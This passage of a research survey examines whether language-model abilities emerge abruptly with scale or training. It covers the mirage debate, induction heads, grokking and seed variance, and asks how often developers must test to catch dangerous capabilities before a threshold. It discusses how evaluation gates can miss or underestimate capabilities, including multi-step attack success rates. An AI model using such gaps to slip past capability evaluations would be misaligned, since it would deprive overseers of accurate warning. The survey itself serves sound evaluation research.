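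Bova and colleagues then cut the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, to represent evaluators who lack the resources to build harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40% with the weaker tests (e^(−0.5 − 0.4) = 0.41) and about 10% with the better ones. Tests for dangers above the threshold matter because they give evaluators more chances to notice a crossing that earlier tests missed.

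From such runs, Bova and colleagues identify two ways testing fails. The first is a biased estimate. Once models pass the levels that the tests cover well, their true danger can quickly rise above the estimate. The second is late detection of the threshold, when evaluators concentrate their tests below it and neglect the levels above. Testing only for the most severe dangers does not solve the problem. When the researchers moved the good tests to levels above 6, detection came about one unit later than with good tests throughout, and evaluators had little warning that the threshold was near. They recommend dividing a limited budget between tests close to the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

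Testing more often would not fix this kind of failure. Bova and colleagues assume that an unchanged test gives the same result each time for a level of danger the model has already reached, so repeating it adds no information. In the logistic example, by contrast, the test is good but used too rarely. A developer can have both problems at once, and testing more often will fix only the second.

The model cannot be used to estimate how late a real testing programme would be. Bova and colleagues could not easily infer detection rates from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test frontier models. Real tests can also produce false positives, and the most serious risks may come from several abilities in combination, which a single scale does not capture. The delays are in units of AI progress, so converting them to months requires knowing how fast danger is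 growing.

### How narrow are real transitions?

Curves that Ruan and colleagues fitted to four BIG-Bench tasks give some idea of real widths. Wei and colleagues had classed all four as emergent. Ruan and colleagues put models from different families on a common scale, the compute that a Llama 2 model would need for the same performance, and published the slope of each curve per tenfold rise in compute. A width follows from each slope as 10^(4.394/slope):

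| Task | Slope | Transition width | Success after 4×, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 6 | 22% |
| Questions in Persian | 2.32 | 78 | 4% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.22 | 95 | 4% |
| Unscrambling words | 2.00 | 157 | 3% |

So even among tasks that looked abrupt, the widths differ by a factor of 25, and scores on three of the four would barely change between fourfold gates. The width also depends on how the model is prompted. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fitted curves imply a width of about 11,000 when models answer directly and about 140 when they reason step by step. An interval between tests that looks short enough with one way of prompting may therefore be too long with another. These were public models from 2024 or earlier doing harmless tasks, so the widths can't be used to estimate those of dangerous abilities in current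 systems.

Average scores can hide narrow transitions. In *EdgeBench* (2026), which tracks how systems learn from their environments over time, the curves for single tasks are often jagged, while the average over many tasks is smooth. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) gives a theoretical explanation, in which success jumps on a task that needs skills at only one level of difficulty but rises smoothly on a task that mixes levels. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, each with a transition width of 2, and their midpoints are spread evenly over a hundredfold range of compute on a logarithmic scale. The average score rises by about 30 points with each fourfold increase in compute, which looks gradual even though about 30 tasks go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding in each of those intervals.

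Averages over training runs can mislead in the same way. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that scores from different runs on a multiple-choice knowledge test fall into separate clusters. A developer usually trains only one model at the largest scale, and it may land in a weak or a strong cluster. A predicted success rate of 31% could then mean a 31% chance of getting a model with the full ability.

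Some tasks don't follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them. The other 28 include tasks where performance gets worse with scale, changes direction or shows no trend, but also "breakthrough" tasks, some of which a logistic curve might fit well. A developer therefore has to check whether each task follows the curve before relying on it.

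A developer choosing a test interval needs to know how common narrow transitions are, rather than the average width. If it is concerned about 100 abilities and one in 50 has a transition width below 4, it should expect two that can go from 10% to 90% success between tests spaced fourfold apart in compute. It would have to measure widths on individual tasks, with the best available elicitation, across several training runs. The models must also be close together in compute. The two largest GPT-3 models are thirteenfold apart, so comparing them can't distinguish a twofold transition from a tenfold one. None of the studies above provides a distribution of widths for dangerous abilities.

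*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) ties the right interval between outside reviews of a developer's systems to how quickly the systems are likely to change and how much each review costs. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring smaller steps in scale when models approach a danger threshold and past tests have underestimated them. The logistic curve gives an idea of how small those steps should be. After 100 failed trials, a developer that cannot rule out a transition width of 5 should test again after a 1.6-fold increase in compute. It could wait for almost a fourfold increase only if it had good evidence that no relevant transition is narrower than 100.

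## Do abilities really jump as models grow, or only the scores?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether steep curves like those in the previous section come from the model or from the scoring. If a model's answers improve steadily and an all-or-nothing score makes the improvement look abrupt, a developer could avoid many surprises by choosing a finer score, but this will not help much if the answers themselves change abruptly.

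### The evidence from 2022

Wei and colleagues took most of their examples of emergent abilities from OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The abilities appeared at very different scales. Writing out intermediate steps began to help LaMDA with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute. GPT-3 managed three-digit addition and subtraction at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and rose above chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, at 3.1 × 10²³. The ability tested by the Word in Context benchmark appeared at about 28,000 times the compute of the eight-digit addition example.

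They also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, labelling a task emergent only if two of them agreed. The share of emergent tasks was highest in categories such as analogical reasoning, truthfulness and emotional understanding, and fairly low in arithmetic and mathematics. They found no clear trend in which kinds of task were emergent, so a developer could not use their list to decide which skills to watch most closely.

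The models within each family were far apart:

| Family | Two largest models (parameters) | Growth in training compute between them |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 69 billion and 137 billion | 5× |
| PaLM | 62 billion and 540 billion | 9× |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion and 175 billion | 14× |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion and 280 billion | 43× |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion and 70 billion | 66× |

On MMLU, the Gopher and Chinchilla models with 7.1 billion parameters scored around 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, while the largest models scored far higher. As with GPT-3's results on addition, there was no model in between, so we can't tell whether testing at every fourfold increase would have caught the rise halfway.

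Wei and colleagues considered whether scoring was responsible for the jumps. For six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped, they measured the model's loss on the right answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. The loss fell steadily even among models whose scores stayed near chance, so the small models were improving in a way that their scores did not show. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at about the scale where the scores began to rise sharply.

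### What an all-or-nothing score does

The best-known reply came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the reported jumps came from the researchers' choice of score. Suppose that the right answer to a problem is L tokens long, and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match score counts the answer only if every token is right, so the expected score is p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

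| Chance that each token is right | Exact-match score | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes three fewer mistakes per answer, but its exact-match score only reaches about 11%. Most of the gain in that score comes from removing the last two mistakes. Small tests make the contrast look even sharper, because if p is 0.5, the model has about a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

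Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this account on arithmetic, using four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped with scale. When the researchers re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer), the improvement became gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that all four models scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected from p^L. But the two largest models differ 26-fold in size, so the evidence for smooth improvement is as coarse as the evidence for jumps.

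They next surveyed the scores that BIG-Bench uses. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, jumps appeared under only 4 of 39 scores, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. When they re-scored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They also warned that a few curves would look abrupt by chance, because more than 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about ten model families produce tens of thousands of curves.

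The 92% figure means less if those two scores are also the most widely used in BIG-Bench. Another weakness is that the survey's automatic measure of emergence gives a low value to a curve that rises slowly before it jumps, because it divides the total change by the typical (median) step between neighbouring models. Accuracies of 2%, 2.1%, 2.2% and 80% get a value of 780, whereas 2%, 6%, 15% and 80% get 8.7. In both cases, a developer who relied on the third model to predict the fourth model's accuracy would badly underestimate it.

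In their last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. Some networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks got steadily better at classifying single handwritten characters but improved abruptly when success required classifying several in a row correctly. The choice of score can therefore create a jump, but this does not prove that it created any particular jump in a language model. The researchers claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages.

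Wei and colleagues had already offered evidence against this explanation. Scores on three of their written-answer tasks still jumped under BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlapping words. Schaeffer and colleagues responded with simulations in which both metrics themselves change sharply. BLEU multiplies together the match rates for word sequences of different lengths, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence can get zero even if most of its words are right. For some tasks, such as unscrambling a word, Wei and colleagues considered exact match the only sensible metric.

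### Later, but no steeper

The p^L model has a consequence that matters for testing intervals. Schaeffer and his co-authors illustrate it with a loss per token that falls as a power of model size N. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(c/N)^a), where c is a constant and a sets how fast the loss falls. The exact-match score for L tokens is

exp(−L(c/N)^a)

Making the model larger by a factor of L^(1/a) cancels the L exactly. On a logarithmic scale of model size, the curve for a long answer therefore has the same shape as the single-token curve but is shifted toward larger models. If a is 1, a ten-token answer needs a model ten times larger than a single token does to reach the same score, and both curves rise from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold increase in size. The long-answer curve looks more abrupt because the smallest models tested are still on its flat part but are already partway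 up the single-token curve.

The same holds if N stands for compute. Exact-match scoring can hide early progress, but in this model the score can rise entirely between two gates only if the underlying loss falls quickly. The fitted curve for three-digit subtraction in the previous section implied a transition width of about 6, which would require an exponent of about 1.7. If the loss on a task falls that fast, the answers themselves are changing quickly, and a finer score would also rise steeply.

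The score on a multiple-choice question flips from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable one, however slowly the probabilities are changing. The score on a test with many questions will jump only if a large share of them flip at about the same scale.

### Jumps that remain under finer scores

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gave the most detailed evidence against the mirage account. The team trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same data and plotted their performance against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss performed alike, whatever their size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) had already found that perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, strongly predicted performance on 74 BIG-Bench tasks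 regardless of model size.

On eight of their twelve test sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems. In the three longest training runs, which each used 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, the researchers tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, so their curves have far more points than those from 2022.

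For MMLU and C-Eval, they then replaced accuracy with the probability of the right option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but not because the models were learning to answer. A model that ignores the question and gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that is often confidently wrong scores worse, and it can improve simply by becoming less confident. Before the threshold, the models in the study did no better than 0.75. Lower confidence may also help explain the smooth Brier curves for LaMDA, because Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger models gave less extreme probabilities.

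The curve bends at the threshold and then climbs gradually. Testers could well find the ability while it was still weak, but they could not have predicted it from their earlier tests. Another developer can't simply watch for a loss of 2.2, because the threshold value depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports later evidence that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

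Some of the jump on MMLU may come from its format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* attributes the abrupt trends on MMLU to models learning to answer in the required form, which is a separate skill from knowing the subject. But GSM8K, which asks for written answers, showed a threshold at the same loss as MMLU, while RACE, a reading test in much the same format as MMLU, showed none. Du and colleagues suggest that question difficulty explains the difference.

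Schaeffer, who led the mirage paper, has since found another complication. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), written with Schoelkopf and colleagues, follows the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step for five model families. Its main example is ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions. On about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. That share fell to about 40% once the probability of the right answer was divided by the total probability of all the listed options. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

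Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 2% to 4%, but raises that of one wrong option from 1% to 5%. It now chooses the wrong answer, even though it gives the right one a higher probability than before. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore the lost predictability because it also depends on the wrong options. So switching to a continuous score, the remedy in 2023, isn't always enough.

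Wrong options in a multiple-choice test can also hide progress in the average score. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models and sorted the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. On the hardest questions, models first got worse with scale and then better. On the easiest, they got better, then worse, then better again. The two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until models began improving again on the easy questions. The overall score then rose sharply.

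For example, one of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave a 29% probability to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one. A model that has learned more physics but still overlooks the negation will do worse on this question. Wu and Lo also re-scored their tasks with a continuous measure based on the right option's share of the probability. Scores on a set of Persian questions then improved smoothly, as they should if the mirage explanation is right, but it doesn't fully explain why scores on MMLU and an arithmetic task still rose sharply.

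### Where the evidence stood by 2026

The strongest recent case for smooth improvement comes from researchers at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models in 130 experiments and found that accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks followed a simple law:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. This is the same curve as the exact-match formula above, with the length of the answer absorbed into A. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest, on GSM8K, was 5.6 points. A 6.7-fold increase is slightly more than Google DeepMind's old sixfold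 testing interval, so for abilities like these a developer could have forecast the result of the next scheduled test quite well.

However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their result therefore describes how an ability grows once tests can detect it. It does not show whether an ability will appear before a developer's next gate if scores are still at chance.

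Lourie and colleagues, who found smooth improvement in only 18 of 46 tasks, also compared two collections of models on ten shared tasks, and the trends differed in shape on three of them. Performance on a test of common sense both rose and fell as models grew in one collection but improved smoothly in the other, and the two versions of the test offered different numbers of answer options. These results can be reconciled with those of Krajewski and colleagues, who kept the design, data and evaluation fixed within each set of models. Improvement may be smooth under those conditions even if no single curve holds across different set-ups. Most developers change their data or methods between models, and so lose some of that regularity.

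Newer studies, however, have found abrupt changes without using an all-or-nothing score. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities a model gave to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. For most of the grammatical patterns, the gap generally widened during the same part of training in which accuracy improved, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. The clusters of training runs in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* also remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still can't say which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

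### Which score matters at a gate?

An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggested that the mirage result might end the worry that larger models will gain abilities unpredictably. That depends on what causes the harm. Schaeffer and his co-authors note that the best score arguably depends on human preferences, and for a dangerous task people care mainly about whether the harm can happen. If an attack works only when all ten of its steps succeed, the probability of harm is p^10, where p is the chance that each step succeeds. Successful attacks can then show a real, sharp rise even if success on each step improves smoothly.

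The 32-step network attack that AISI simulated shows how much a small change in reliability can matter. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that got about 96.3% of steps right would complete the attack in 3 of 10 attempts on average, and one that got about 98.4% right would complete it in 6 of 10. A model that got 90% right would complete only 3% of its attacks, so there would be about a 70% chance that ten attempts would all fail. But testers who counted steps would notice that it got through nearly nine on average before its first failure.

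The smooth score is therefore useful as a warning, and the power-law model can be used to estimate roughly how early the warning would come. The next table compares success rates on a single step and on a ten-step task. The lead is how much more compute the ten-step task needs to reach the same rate.

| Exponent (a) | Growth in compute from 10% to 90% success | Lead of the single-step score |
|---|---|---|
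| 0.5 | 480× | 100× |
| 1 | 22× | 10× |
| 2 | 4.7× | 3.2× |
| 3 | 2.8× | 2.2× |

With an exponent of 1, testers who run a test each time compute quadruples would see the single steps become reliable at least one test before the whole task did. With an exponent of 2 or more, the single steps lead by less than the interval between tests, so both improvements could happen between the same two tests.

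An exact-match score from single attempts can also make a model look safer than it is, because attackers can try again. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker who can run it 1,000 times has a 62% chance of at least one success. If the attacker can tell which step failed and give the model up to three tries at each step, one pass through the task succeeds about 26% of the time. A skilled person could also do the steps that the model can't. A gate should therefore measure success with as many attempts and as much help as a realistic attacker would have. For some harms a partial success is enough, and in those cases the finer score measures the danger directly.

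### When can testers build a smooth score in advance?

Schaeffer and his co-authors re-scored tasks on which researchers had already seen a jump, but a developer has to choose the score before the ability appears. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter test of the mirage account that is closer to the developer's situation. Researchers would fit a continuous score to models below the threshold, use it to predict the scale at which the all-or-nothing score should rise sharply, and then check the prediction. If the continuous score itself jumped, that would be evidence of a real discontinuity.

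Partial progress is easy to measure in arithmetic, because each problem has one right answer and testers can count the wrong digits. It is almost as easy to measure on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, if testers also track the wrong options and compare the result with guessing. For a task with no single right answer, such as writing an exploit, testers can define milestones that most successful attempts must pass. Anthropic's Firefox test used a simple version of this, giving half a point for partial control of the browser.

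Milestones give a useful warning only if they cover the hardest part of the task. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on nine steps and 1% of the time on the tenth. Its average success rate per step is 89%, but it completes the whole task less than 1% of the time. If it then masters the tenth step, the average rises by only ten points, while the rate of completed tasks rises to 90%. Testers should therefore report the weakest step separately. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* uses a comparable measure for addition, judging each answer by the loss on its worst token.

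Testers also need to know how success on the steps combines into success on the task. The formula p^L assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge is not true. If a model averages 50% per step on a ten-step task because it gets either every step right or every step wrong, it completes half its attempts, about 500 times as many as the formula predicts. With an average of 90% per step, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. Running some complete attempts alongside the separate steps would narrow that range, but only if there are enough of them to detect a low rate.

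None of this helps with dangers that nobody has yet described, because testers have no answer key or list of milestones from which to build a finer score. Wei and colleagues warned that such dangers could emerge as abilities do.

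## Why do abilities appear abruptly during a single training run?

Some abilities still jump when tests use a finer score, so part of the abruptness must come from how networks learn. Checkpoints from a single run show this better than finished models of different sizes, because the checkpoints can be much closer together in compute. In small networks, researchers can also inspect and alter the parts that change. The best-understood case is a network learning to copy.

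### How an induction head works

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, and its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token and draws most information from those with the highest weights. These weights form the head's attention pattern. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text.

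Suppose that a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached the word "Mrs" again. Two heads in different layers combine to predict "Dursley":

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now carries a record that "Mrs" came just before it.
2. A copying head in a later layer, working from the new "Mrs", gives most weight to positions that carry this record. That leads it to "Dursley".
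3. The copying head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The procedure works for any words, including random sequences that never appeared in training, but it also causes errors. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked at models' predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter book. Once models had induction heads, they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

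The Anthropic team followed 34 transformers through training. The small ones had one to six layers, and a series of larger ones had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, the team compared a model's loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th, where it has much more preceding text to use. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the later token gets about 1.5 times as much probability on average. In the small models, the change came between about 1 and 3 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump where the loss briefly fell faster. In a large model, these changes happen in the first 1% or 2% of training.

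Timing alone does not prove that induction heads cause the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the models. They changed the design of some so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. One-layer models then went through the change, which they normally never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models (which lack a transformer's other main component) eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for the larger series is weaker because it consists of correlations across about 15 checkpoints per model, mostly spaced a factor of two apart. Another change at the same time could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

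### A change that fits inside one doubling

The clearest public example comes from Pythia, a family of open language models for which EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints per training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested five of these runs on random sequences that repeat, measuring how much better the models predicted the second copy than the first. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the advantage was 0.022 nats per token, meaning the models gave the correct token about 2% more probability in the second copy. At the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, it was 9.7 nats, or about 16,000 times the probability. The change happened between the same two checkpoints in all five runs, whose models had 70 million to 410 million parameters. The previous-token head had already formed by the earlier checkpoint, so it may be possible to forecast the change.

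For a model of fixed size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so the later checkpoint used 1.95 times as much compute as the earlier one. Even a developer who tested at every doubling of compute, OpenAI's interval in 2023, could see no copying at one test and fully developed copying at the next.

The two checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, are only 488 training steps apart. Those steps nearly double the compute used so far, but the same number starting from step 100,000 would add only about half a percent. If tests are scheduled by proportional increases in compute, a change that takes a fixed number of steps therefore fills much less of the interval between tests when it comes late in training. A test would fall in the middle of such a change only by luck.

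### Why the change is abrupt

One likely reason is that neither head is much use for copying without the other, because the copying head searches a record that the previous-token head creates. Training strengthens each head according to how much that would reduce the loss, so both grow very slowly at first.

A simple model shows the effect. Let x and y be the strengths of the two parts, let the ability be s = xy, and let the loss be ½(1 − xy)². Training changes each strength in the direction that lowers the loss:

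dx/dt = y(1 − xy) and dy/dt = x(1 − xy)

If the two strengths start equal, it follows that

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

This is the logistic curve again, with training time in place of the logarithm of compute. The time the ability takes to develop depends on how weak it is at the start:

| Ability at the start | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 90% | Ratio of the two times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
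| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 1.4 |

The climb from 10% to 90% always takes 2.2 units of time, but the wait before it varies. After a longer wait, total compute therefore grows by a smaller factor during the climb.

Real networks have many more parts, but small ones show the same long plateau and sudden rise. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, then rose to 99.99% as its induction heads formed. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version of the task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and found that the length of the plateau grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the amount of text the model must search makes the plateau about four times as long.

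*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the search for the right attention pattern accounted for most of the delay in learning two artificial tasks. The researchers knew which tokens mattered in each task. In the first, a model saw 16 bits and had to work out, for each output, whether a particular set of eight contained an odd number of ones. It made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but when the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in fewer than 1,000. In the second, longer sequences produced longer plateaus, but with the same kind of bias the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at any length.

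### Grokking

When induction heads form, the loss on the training text falls abruptly. In grokking, performance on unseen examples improves abruptly, but only after the model has fit its training data.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96. In this system 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. They trained the network on half of all possible equations, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol. It answered nearly all of those correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy on that half came close to perfect only near 1,000,000 steps.

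Accuracy on new equations rose somewhere within that tenfold range, so the experiment does not show a rise so abrupt that tests at every fourfold increase in steps would miss it. The choice of test questions is a more practical concern, because a tester who used equations from the training set would have seen a near-perfect score hundreds of thousands of steps before the model could solve new ones. Training accuracy did not indicate that this later improvement was coming.

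Power and colleagues chose settings that made the delay especially long. They turned off weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small and greatly helped generalisation in their other experiments. With more training data, performance on seen and unseen equations improved closer together in time. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, so grokking depends heavily on the training set-up. A long phase of memorising also requires a network to see the same examples many times, but the language models Olsson and colleagues studied never saw the same training data twice.

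### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

If networks learn skills in jumps, it may seem odd that their overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. They suppose that what a model learns consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that it either has a skill or lacks it. It learns the most frequently useful skills first. If k is a skill's rank in that order, the share of tokens on which it helps is proportional to

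k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose also that each skill reduces the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. Once a model has learned the first n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the total frequency of the remaining ones. Adding up those frequencies gives approximately

n^−α / α

so the loss falls as a smooth power law even though every skill arrives in a jump. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the number of skills learned after S training steps grows as S^(1/(α+1)).

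Michaud and colleagues trained a network on 500 small tasks, some much more common in the data than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each task, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

Across Pythia models of different sizes, the measured α was about 0.083. With that value, a fourfold increase in training steps would give a model about 3.6 times as many skills but reduce its reducible loss by only 10%. Nearly three-quarters of the skills present at one gate would have been absent at the previous one. Most of these new skills would rarely be useful in ordinary text, but a skill that is rare in the training data can still be dangerous.

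The evidence that real language models work this way is mixed. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on single tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply once, but on most it fell at several sizes. Their model can explain the second group if predicting those tokens draws on several skills. But they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one run per size.

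### The same model trained ten times

Baherwani and colleagues could check this using repeated runs of Pythia models at five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with ten seeds at each size. Nine of the ten seeds came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which varied the starting parameters and how the training text was divided into batches, but kept the model design and the text the same.

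Four tasks tested whether a model could predict the next token:

- finishing the second copy of a string of numbers
- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text
- giving the next entry in a numbered list
- choosing the right person's name in a sentence about two people

The researchers counted an ability as present if, at the end of training, the model's most probable next token was correct. They then searched for the first checkpoint at which this was true.

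The same ability appeared at very different points in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to copy the string, and larger models learned earlier on average. The task with two names was harder, and even above 100 million parameters it was common for most runs to fail to learn it. In the runs that succeeded, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Because probability is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump.

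After the first 1,000 steps, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so an ability that appears between two checkpoints near step 20,000 does so within about a 5% increase in compute. These results are for single prompts, and different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. A test with many prompts would therefore show a more gradual rise.

To look for what had changed inside the models, the team then ran the last checkpoint without an ability and the first checkpoint with it on the same prompt. They copied one head's attention pattern from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, which changed only which tokens that head drew on, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. After trying every head, they copied the patterns of the 16 most helpful ones together, and the earlier checkpoint then did nearly as well as the later one. Copying fewer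 patterns helped less. Finishing the string, for example, required both a previous-token head and a copying head.

This is better evidence of cause than a coincidence in timing. The earlier checkpoint had most of what it needed and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. But the researchers chose the 16 heads because they helped on that prompt, so some of the gain may not carry over to other prompts. For copying in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads for different prompts overlapped on average nearly five times as much as random sets would, though in one run the overlap was barely above chance. The method also needs a later checkpoint that has the ability, so testers can't use it to warn that the ability is coming. The researchers didn't test whether brief fine-tuning would have brought out the ability in the earlier checkpoint. If it would, a model could pass a gate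 that it would fail after a little more training.

Larger models may learn earlier because they have more attention heads. Adding heads consistently helped in the artificial tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head is a separate search for the right pattern.

Some abilities appear at more consistent times. In 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seeds, Howe found that copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range of only 1.3-fold. Average scores on standard benchmarks also vary little between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues compared 50 Pythia runs and found only two clear outliers, both in runs whose loss had spiked. But on individual questions, agreement between runs of the same size was only about halfway between chance and perfect, so two models with the same benchmark score can differ in what they can do. A developer can't assume that a skill that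 appeared at a certain point in one run will appear at the same point in the next.

### When a changing probability looks like a threshold

The effect of seeds is easiest to see with hundreds of runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers trained 200 small transformers at each model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results had two peaks, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others mostly failing. As model size increased, the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually.

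The experiments also showed one real threshold. In one series, models with fewer than three layers almost never succeeded, whatever their seed. At three layers, a group of successful runs suddenly appeared, but most runs still failed until the models were larger. An ability can therefore become possible at a size well below the one at which a single run is likely to show it.

The scores of small transformers trained to turn statements into questions had two peaks for a different reason. The correct rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question by moving "does" to the front. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". The training examples fitted both rules. Three-layer models applied neither consistently and scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Extra layers made the models more consistent, but the six-layer models didn't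 all learn the same rule. Most scored 100%, and some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

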